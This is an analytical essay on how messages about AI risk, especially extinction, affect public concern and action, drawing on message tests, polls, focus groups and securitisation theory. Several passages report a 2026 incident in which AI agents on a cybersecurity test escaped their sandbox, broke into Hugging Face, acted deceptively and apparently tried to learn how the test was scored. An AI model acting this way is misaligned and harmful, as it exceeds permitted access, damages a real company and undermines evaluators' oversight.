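Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

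For example, suppose three people see the same four messages:

| Person | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | Jobs | Extinction |
| Bashir | Children | Extinction |
| Carla | Jobs | Weapons |

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Jobs then scores 2/3, children 1/3, weapons −1/3 and extinction −2/3. Unlike a rating scale, MaxDiff makes people choose, and it gets a lot of information from two quick answers. Amy's two answers reveal her preference in five of the six possible pairs, all except children against weapons.

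But the method only measures how messages compare with each other. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero and some messages have to fall below it. If Amy would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages and Bashir wouldn't sign one whatever he read, their answers wouldn't reveal that difference.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People tended to pick messages on the other three themes as worst, including existential risk, which had the lowest average. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so the low average for existential risk is probably not due to chance in who saw which messages.

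Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it did worst in every group. One bad message can also lower a theme's average. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so poorly that the mental health theme would have averaged zero without it. Other messages about extinction might therefore do better than the three tested, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

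It is less clear whether a high score predicts action. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they also describe people as choosing the most "compelling" message. Someone could find a message about their job compelling and do nothing political about it. Focus groups suggested that many people would react this way, because participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore be quite bad at getting people to contact a representative.

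The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, produced the paper with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand action on AI, including its existential risks, and they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do worse than the others. But they had already argued on psychological grounds that it would, and they also wrote the messages.

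### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues blame two barriers besides the reluctance to think about death. People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so forecasts of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic. They also engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an event that has never happened. The researchers concede that there is no direct evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

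The message test can't provide that evidence, because it shows which messages lost but not why. It counts slightly against the first explanation, since messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably made people think of death too, yet they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. A lack of precedent seems more plausible. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected American opinion, and Trippenbach and colleagues point out that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Many also remembered the Second World War.

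Google search data suggest the same thing. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but have stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. A real death may therefore have led people to look for a remedy when years of expert warnings had not. However, someone worried about extinction might search for "AI takeover" or the name of a book instead, and people who search for regulation don't necessarily ask politicians for it.

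### A petition in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that included a real petition. The figures here come from a forum post about the trial, which dates it to March 2026. The post describes a randomised experiment with 3,467 British adults, which the researchers had registered in advance. People spent time reading about AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. The post gives these scores out of 100:

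| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a petition for AI regulation.

Extinction scores 14 on the index and environmental harm scores 100, so extinction looks about a seventh as effective. But that depends on how the researchers built the index, which the post doesn't explain. A score of 100 may only mean that a harm did best. If zero means no more effect than reading nothing, the same scores could describe a small gap or a large one. If reading about environmental harm raised the share of people who signed from 25 to 30 per cent, reading about extinction raised it to 25.7 per cent, a gap of about 4 percentage points. If environmental harm raised the share from 10 to 40 per cent, extinction raised it to 14.2 per cent, a gap of about 26 points.

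The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which description of harm led people to sign. People who read about extinction may have signed almost as often as the others, or hardly at all.

The trial may also have been too small to detect differences between groups. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), an earlier plan for such experiments, proposed dividing people in each country into eight groups. If the British trial did this, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than 6 percentage points in signing rates between two groups could easily be due to chance. An index that combined several questions might be more precise.

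Nadel, who directs Social Change Lab, had posted the plan as a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where people pledge money to projects. The appeal had raised nothing with 15 days left, so it doesn't show who paid for the trial. The Lab has a stake in the subject. It offered its research to "a future AI safety movement" in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), and it planned to advise at least two AI advocacy groups. Its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Readers may want to know about these ties because environmental harms came first in the trial, although random assignment and a registered plan leave less room for anyone's preferences to affect the result.

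*Monthly contestation updates* (2026), from The Contentious Politics of AI Network, reports a different top result from Social Change Lab's research, though it may be referring to a different study. It says people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, which was "therefore" the subject most likely to prompt protest. The "therefore" is a guess, since concern doesn't always lead to action.

The winning message also depends on which harms the researchers include. The American test had no messages about environmental harm, and the British trial apparently didn't cover children and AI companions. But messages about jobs beat messages about extinction in both countries, even though the researchers used different methods, which makes this the best-supported result in this group of studies.

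### When part of the danger has already happened

Neither test included a case of an AI that had already escaped human control. Campaigners gained a real example in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models.

The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt from second to second, which can reveal which sentence loses an audience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, one in late July and the other in August.

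The July script argued that people should worry about a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story made catastrophic risks plausible to people who would otherwise have dismissed them as scaremongering.

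This fits the idea that people need a precedent. It is also awkward for campaigners who rely on famous signatories, as the 2023 statement did. People who distrust technology executives have little reason to believe their warnings, but may still believe that a break-in took place.

Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their ratings, and doesn't name a client. The August script differed in other ways too. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Either change could have helped, and nobody heard the old script in August for comparison. The firm also tested an optimistic script against regulation, but describes its arguments as weak, so stronger ones might have won over more of the audience.

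Campaigners may not need people to believe in a catastrophe. In July, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Engagious recommends measures including government tests of AI systems, reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation". Campaigners who want to halt AI development completely might still need to persuade people that the danger is extreme.

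Engagious recommends that speakers start with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the break-in, move on to catastrophe, and finally propose laws. MaxDiff tests these subjects against each other, while Engagious puts them in one speech. A message about extinction could lose every comparison with a message about jobs and still make a speech more persuasive. A researcher could test this by giving half of an audience the speech without the part about catastrophe.

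In the break-in, agents got out of a test and attacked a real company. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of agents for a time, but much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Leaving that out makes the story sound more like a rebellion, and a speaker who includes it can still reasonably argue that agents that will hack a company over a test score are dangerous.

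People may also find extinction more plausible after hearing a full argument than after reading one line. The Harvard talk described earlier, held in March 2026, was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues had suspected that such a stark message would make most people defensive. But in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the talk, 60 per cent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it.

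In this self-selected audience, 93 per cent already agreed at the start that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. The rise to 96 per cent afterwards amounts to about three people. The survey had no comparison group, and it measured opinions, not whether anyone joined a campaign.

### Subject, wording and the chance of success

A message about jobs and a message about extinction differ in more than their subject. The jobs message is usually about something that may happen soon to the reader, and she can often picture it. If she prefers it, she may care more about jobs, or she may simply prefer a concrete message. A researcher could separate the two by writing both kinds of message about each subject:

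| | Totals and probabilities | Particular people |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "AI could eliminate one job in twenty by 2030." | "Dan trained for six years, and his firm has just replaced him with a program." |
| Extinction | "There is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill all 8 billion of us." | "If this goes wrong, your daughter won't live to finish school." |

The wording matters if both messages in the right-hand column beat the ones beside them, and the subject matters if both messages about jobs beat the ones below them. None of the tests described here makes this comparison, and none compares the language of expected value with plainer language. An advocate therefore can't learn from their results whether to stop talking about extinction or to talk about it differently.

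*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the arguments developers make to show that a system is safe enough, includes advice on wording for officials. It recommends saying that something bad will happen 10 per cent of the time, because saying that it won't happen 90 per cent of the time may encourage people to take risks. The advice draws on behavioural economics, not on a test with AI risks.

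People may also act because they expect to win. The forum post about the British trial compares a petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures, with a London protest about AI in February 2026, which drew about 300 people. It treats the difference as a sign that extinction doesn't mobilise people. But signing a petition takes a minute, while a protest can take most of a day. A data centre's neighbours can also ask for one local decision and have a fair chance of getting it.

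Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI, which wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, organised the London protest with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. People came because of concerns about work, art and democracy as well as safety. About 300 attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Because people's motives were mixed, neither the small crowd nor the growth is strong evidence of whether the extinction message moves people to act.

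Field trials avoid some of these problems by measuring what people do in ordinary life. *Tell don’t ask* reports a trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, that measured clicks on links about local climate talks among more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Telling people to come drew more clicks than asking them, especially next to a picture of the damage from climate change. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* adds that pictures of diverse groups, which the campaigners used to make people feel included, did less well. The best approach worked much better in Birmingham than in Cardiff.

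An AI group could run the same kind of trial with messages about jobs and extinction. It would need to count the people who came to the talk as well as those who clicked. In the large climate experiment described earlier, a gloomy message increased sharing but reduced the effort people put into planting trees, so the message that gets the most clicks might not bring the most people to the talk.

### Legislators and committed minorities

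A campaign doesn't always need to persuade the average person. Suppose a group sends a message about jobs to 1,000 people and a message about extinction to another 1,000. The jobs message makes 400 people slightly more willing to act, and 5 of them ring their representative. The extinction message has no effect on 950 people, but 20 of the other 50 ring. A survey about willingness to act would favour the jobs message, even though the extinction message produced four times as many calls.

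Nobody has shown that messages about AI work like this, but it is plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people already in the AI safety community are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger. The community is small, but its members have founded organisations and spent years on the problem. A message that recruits one more such person could help a campaign more than one that only persuades a hundred people to agree.

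The same paper uses an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to identify two groups that are especially likely to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, often join protests and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about the wider world. For example, 57 per cent are concerned about AI making decisions in war. Messages about jobs may suit the first group, while the second might respond to larger dangers. The message test was a separate survey of Americans in general, so it can't show which message would get World Guardians to act.

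Legislators are an even smaller audience. The campaign group ControlAI warns British politicians directly about catastrophic AI risk. According to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, the group says that more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties support its calls for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. Giving public support is a bigger step than ticking a box in a survey. Campaigners can also spend half an hour answering a politician's questions, while respondents to a MaxDiff survey spend a few seconds on each message. Legislators are also expected, as part of their job, to think about disasters that most voters will never consider.

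ControlAI's record therefore makes it hard to argue that talk of catastrophe always puts people off. It doesn't show that talking about catastrophe works better than talking about other subjects, because nobody took a message about jobs to a similar group of politicians. The figure also comes from ControlAI itself. Some of the politicians may have supported the campaign because colleagues had, or because they already wanted stricter rules for other reasons. Supporting a campaign is also much easier for them than voting against their party.

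Even if legislators respond well to warnings about extinction, they may want to know that voters care about AI too. A group could then talk to legislators about extinction and to voters about jobs. This might be effective, but the two audiences would hear different reasons for the same law.

### Choosing a message for its effect

Suppose a campaigner fears extinction above everything else, but tells parents only about the dangers of chatbots. Even if everything she tells them is true, they will be mistaken about her main reason for campaigning. This could divide them later if the government offers parental controls in return for dropping a plan to test powerful AI systems. The parents may want to accept, but the campaigner will want to refuse, and the parents will discover that chatbots were not her main concern.

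Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about present harms could produce only narrow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. They hope it will instead lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They want campaigners to make that connection deliberately. Explaining it to supporters would answer most of the charge of dishonesty, which otherwise seems fair.

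Silence about extinction also does wider harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the failure to discuss existential risk properly as a danger in its own right. It calls for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling the public what they honestly think, and cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If every expert who fears extinction talks about jobs instead because that message does better in tests, the public will reasonably conclude that experts are worried about jobs. Warnings about extinction will then sound even stranger, and may do worse in later tests.

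One reply is that people often choose reasons to suit their audience. A doctor may warn a vain young smoker about wrinkles instead of cancer. This seems acceptable because smoking does cause wrinkles, and quitting helps prevent both. The comparison works for AI only when the same measure addresses both extinction and the more immediate harm used to win support, as safety tests might. Paying people who lose their jobs to AI may be a good idea, but it does nothing to prevent extinction.

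A speaker can also have several sincere concerns and choose only which to mention first. The script Engagious recommends begins with jobs and children but includes catastrophe before the request for support. Listeners who find the talk of catastrophe absurd can still back the law for the earlier reasons, and they know what the speaker thinks. The same standard of openness applies to someone who cares mainly about jobs but talks to a minister about extinction to get a meeting.

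## What do polls on AI and human survival measure?

Polls give very different pictures of how much the public fears an AI catastrophe, mostly because their questions measure different things. In American polls from 2026, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 73 per cent of adults were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues.

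### From 27 to 73 per cent

The lowest figure for extinction comes from a poll by the American magazine *The Argument*, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Three more polls followed in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the polling firm Public First's survey for the news site Politico. The other two are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the Quinnipiac poll's sample size.

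| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | 16 to 18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
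| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September 2026; 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to answer yes to, because someone who gives AI only a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity can still be very concerned about it. *The Argument*'s 27 per cent includes only voters who think extinction is likely.

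Even questions about likelihood can produce very different figures. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53 per cent of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, about twice *The Argument*'s figure seven months later. I doubt that half of those people had changed their minds. "Destroy humanity" may suggest a ruined civilisation with survivors, whereas *The Argument* asked about extinction. *The Argument* also polled only registered voters.

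Politico's 63 per cent combines three answers, and it falls to 37 per cent without the most popular one, "moderate". The research on climate reports found that people disagree about what such words mean, so one respondent may call a 5 per cent risk moderate and another may call it very small. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, an article on a Polish news site, reports that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent saw none.

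Journalists then summarised these answers in stronger or vaguer words. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, the figure should be 78 per cent, because people who see a very small risk also think AI could destroy humanity. But many readers will take the sentence as a prediction, and only the 17 per cent who answered "almost certain" clearly made one. Interia reported "at least moderate" as a serious threat.

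CBS News also presented worry as expectation. Its article describes Americans who worry that AI will harm people, but its video report is called *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*. People can worry about harm without expecting it, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

Some people who worry about human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than an AI that escapes human control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people who use AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News also found more concern about human misuse. Some of Quinnipiac's 73 per cent may therefore have pictured a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and they might want different laws from people who fear an AI takeover.

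### Asking without mentioning AI

All of these pollsters mentioned AI and a catastrophe in the same question, which may have suggested the connection. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, avoids this by asking Americans to list the three events they consider most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

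| Survey | Listed AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The true rise since December 2025 could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, rather than the 10 measured, because each survey had about 300 participants. Chance differences in who took part probably don't explain the whole rise. But the participants were volunteers on Prolific, who may use AI more than most Americans do. The Observatory also warns that some didn't take the questions seriously, and it considers the trend more meaningful than the 34 per cent figure itself.

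Calling these respondents "aware" also overstates what the question measures. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still list three causes, and AI can enter the top three because people have become less worried about asteroids. But the answers show which dangers come to mind when people think about extinction. A third of people named AI unprompted, while about three-quarters told Quinnipiac they were concerned about it after an interviewer raised it. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but many of the concerned people probably hadn't given the subject much thought.

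Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, repeating and extending questions from other pollsters. It gave a related warning about its own poll: people sometimes form an opinion on the spot because they are asked for one, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Opinions formed on the spot may not last beyond the interview.

### Concern and priority

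Jain reports that 27 per cent of voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 25 per cent of voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. So only about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. They made up roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, and about 5 per cent of everyone else ranked AI as high. Thinking extinction likely seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters made AI a priority.

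Some of these voters may find extinction too remote or unstoppable to vote on, and others may have said "likely" without meaning much by it. But Jain's title goes too far in claiming that they "don't care". A voter who can't pay her rent and has a sick child may choose those problems as her top two, and AI could still be third on her list.

Pollsters get much larger figures when people rate each goal separately instead of choosing between them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation.

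One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, put job losses first, including possibly his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, but said he couldn't control what happens. A questionnaire could count him as concerned about both dangers, even though he ranked job losses higher and saw no way to act on the other.

### Changing the alternatives

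Support for a policy depends on what people think would happen without it. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, tested this on 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a temporary ban on more powerful systems beats having no regulation but loses heavily to mandatory safety standards. Politico and Quinnipiac asked about similar halts in September, with other alternatives:

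| Poll | Alternative to a halt | Chose a halt | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Politico | Continued development, for its benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac | Slower development, or one of two other options | 30% | 47% for slower development |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The proposed halts differed. Quinnipiac's, for example, would last until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. But a voter who likes standards best and no regulation least could consistently choose a halt in the first row and reject it in the last. Campaigners for a pause and their opponents can quote different figures from the same survey, 63 and 21 per cent respectively.

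The institute found the same pattern for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. When the alternative was a local data centre with no special rules for AI, 57 per cent of voters wanted a ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, 38 per cent did. The institute calls these "two framings" of the same ban. The ban was worded the same way both times, but the alternative changed, so voters who switched were responding to the safeguards and not just to how they were described. Reporting either figure as the share of voters who oppose data centres would be misleading.

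The institute also asked eight questions about federal oversight of AI and found support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent. Support was highest when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation, and lowest when the question was about testing the most capable models for threats to national security. The range therefore reflects differences in policy as well as wording. To isolate the effect of wording, the institute would need to ask about a single policy in different but logically equivalent wordings.

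The institute wants regulation, so its wording deserves some suspicion. The standards in its question would stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility with users. The institute says its main questions also gave the argument against regulation. Quinnipiac, a university poll, found that 86 per cent would require independent safety standards even if they slowed development. So most Americans probably favour mandatory standards, though neither poll shows how many would vote for a candidate because of them.

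### Why worry grew

Americans' worry about AI grew, but the timing varied by question. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports Quinnipiac's figures for March. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked its own question for several years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023.

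| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50% in June 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley and Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | Nearly 40% in 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
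| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |

People commonly suggest three causes for the rise in 2026. One is the summer's incidents, above all the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Another is the warnings from insiders in September. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, because he thought AI companies were endangering civilisation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The third is that journalists and campaigners increasingly framed AI as a threat to human survival.

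The September warnings came too late to have caused Quinnipiac's rise or the Observatory's rise to 34 per cent. The break-in can't have caused Quinnipiac's either, because that rise was complete by mid-March. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents caused its rise, but its previous survey was in December, so the rise could equally have happened in February, before those incidents.

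The dates also give a little evidence on the distraction hypothesis. Between March and September, warnings about human survival multiplied, but the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. Common Dreams reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. If the warnings distracted people from present harms, the effect wasn't large enough to lower these figures, though the figures might have risen more without the warnings.

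The effect of the September warnings on public opinion is harder to judge. Politico's pollsters began polling on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, but they had not asked the same question in August. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings. Pollsters often ask about a subject when it is already in the news, so they tend to have no recent results from before the event for comparison.

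Many people took the warnings seriously even though they distrusted the people giving them. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in these leaders. People may still believe a company leader they distrust when what he says could hurt his own business.

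YouGov's figures suggest a fourth cause, party politics. Conservatives could read about the same break-in and warnings as liberals, but their concern was no higher in 2026 than in 2023. Between those years, Donald Trump, who dismisses fears of extinction, had returned to the presidency. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar divergence. Between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats' confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Overall confidence barely changed, so the total alone does not show either shift.

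American party politics can't fully explain how worried people are, though. Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, between 55 and 65 per cent of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Irtafax.

Comparing age groups is even less informative because the results conflict. Gallup (2026) found that opinion had worsened most among young adults, and the Associated Press poll found more worry among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey of likely voters, 41 per cent of people under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Differences in the questions or the samples could explain the reversal.

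### What asking the same people again would add

Polls that repeat a question with new people each time can't separate the effects of events that happen close together. The break-in, the reports about it and the insiders' warnings all came within about ten weeks, so surveys in June and September would show only their combined effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated its questions after a few months, but its second survey ended on 19 July, too early to measure much of the reaction to the break-in. Weekly surveys would help separate the effects of events on different dates. They still wouldn't separate the effect of an incident from the effect of its framing, because most people learn about an incident through someone's description of it. "Rogue AI escapes" and "agents cheat on a test" can both describe the same break-in.

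In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly. Suppose they interview 1,000 people in June and again in September, and the number concerned about extinction rises from 500 to 600. A time series would show only the 10-percentage-point rise, while a panel might show that 150 people became concerned and 50 stopped. The researchers could ask both groups what they had heard between the interviews.

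Suppose concern rose from 50 to 68 per cent among the half of the panel who had heard about the break-in, and from 50 to 52 per cent among the other half. That would suggest the break-in raised concern, but people who had heard about it probably follow the news and may have heard the warnings too. The researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing people who had heard only about the break-in with people who had heard only the warnings. Many of the panel might not have heard about the break-in, as most people in Engagious' focus groups had not.

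A panel would also show whether liberals became more worried or worried people became more liberal. Both would look the same in YouGov's figures. Pew already has a standing panel and could follow its members this way. It would need some new participants each time for comparison, because answering questions about AI and extinction every few weeks may make people notice the subject in the news and become worried.

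## Has the choice of words changed what governments, companies and funders do?

In November 2023, the British government said that its new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems for bias, among other dangers. Fifteen months later, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Both changes came in one announcement, but that doesn't show that the new word caused the decision. Ministers may choose a word to suit a decision they have already made, and a new government or a shocking event can change both wording and policy at once. The order of events helps to tell these cases apart, as do the reasons that decision-makers give, though they have an interest in giving reasons that make them look good.

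### Calling something a threat to survival

Securitisation theory, from the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the best-known account of how official words change what governments may do. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, usually the nation, and calls for measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or rule by decree. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the claim can make these measures legitimate only if a relevant audience accepts it.

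Suppose a minister tells parliament that AI agents could destroy the country, and asks for the power to seize data centres without a court order. If parliament agrees, she has securitised AI. If parliament instead passes a law on inspections, with the usual debates and appeals, AI remains part of ordinary politics, however frightening her speech was.

Securitisation scholars use "existential threat" for a danger to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect. A hostile army can be an existential threat to a small country without being an existential risk to humanity. The danger doesn't have to be real, since securitisation depends only on whether the speaker persuades people, so we can't use the theory to judge whether fears about AI are justified.

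*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and journalists. It distinguishes the language of threat, which involves an enemy and an emergency, from the language of risk, which concerns conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions. It classifies the 2023 extinction statement as language of threat because the statement names extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. That classification seems too strong, since the statement's signatories asked for no exceptional power.

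Two US government documents differ in how much emphasis they put on regulation and military uses of AI. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, about 20 per cent of the passages that researchers coded concerned regulation, and under 2 per cent concerned military uses. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 3 per cent concerned regulation and 11 per cent concerned military uses. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

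But this doesn't show that risk language leads to regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count talk of regulation as one sign of risk language, so the two are bound to appear together. They also suggest that an institution's job shapes its vocabulary. A national security commission, for example, will look for enemies whatever terms are popular.

### Why threats to humanity rarely unite governments

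Securitisation usually concerns threats to a nation, but Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, studied what happens when the threat is to humanity. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy built around the survival of humankind. He later wrote a dissertation on why governments repeatedly fail to take exceptional action against such dangers; its abstract appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

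There is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so Sears argues that the outcome depends on the great powers. They may agree on strong measures if their leaders mainly fear the shared danger, but each will put its own power first if they mainly fear each other. He names three conditions that influence which fear is stronger: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people warning of each danger have over their own government, and what the leaders themselves believe.

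His cases are the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. In the first case, American and Soviet leaders knew what the bomb could do to a city, but neither trusted the other enough to give up the chance to have it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as an emergency for all humanity has failed so far. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the bomb to examine how states adopt a dangerous technology and then become stuck with it.

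This record is discouraging, but expecting exceptional measures sets a high standard. Governments protected the ozone layer with an ordinary treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the convention that bans them. Measures that states take on AI out of self-interest could likewise protect everyone. If the US government made companies guard their most advanced models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

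National fears can also make the shared danger worse. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up development of artificial general intelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, uses Sears's theory to criticise similar thinking in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which presented AI as a contest that the free world must win against China. An advocate who convinces officials that AI is extremely dangerous cannot control whether they see that danger as shared or national.

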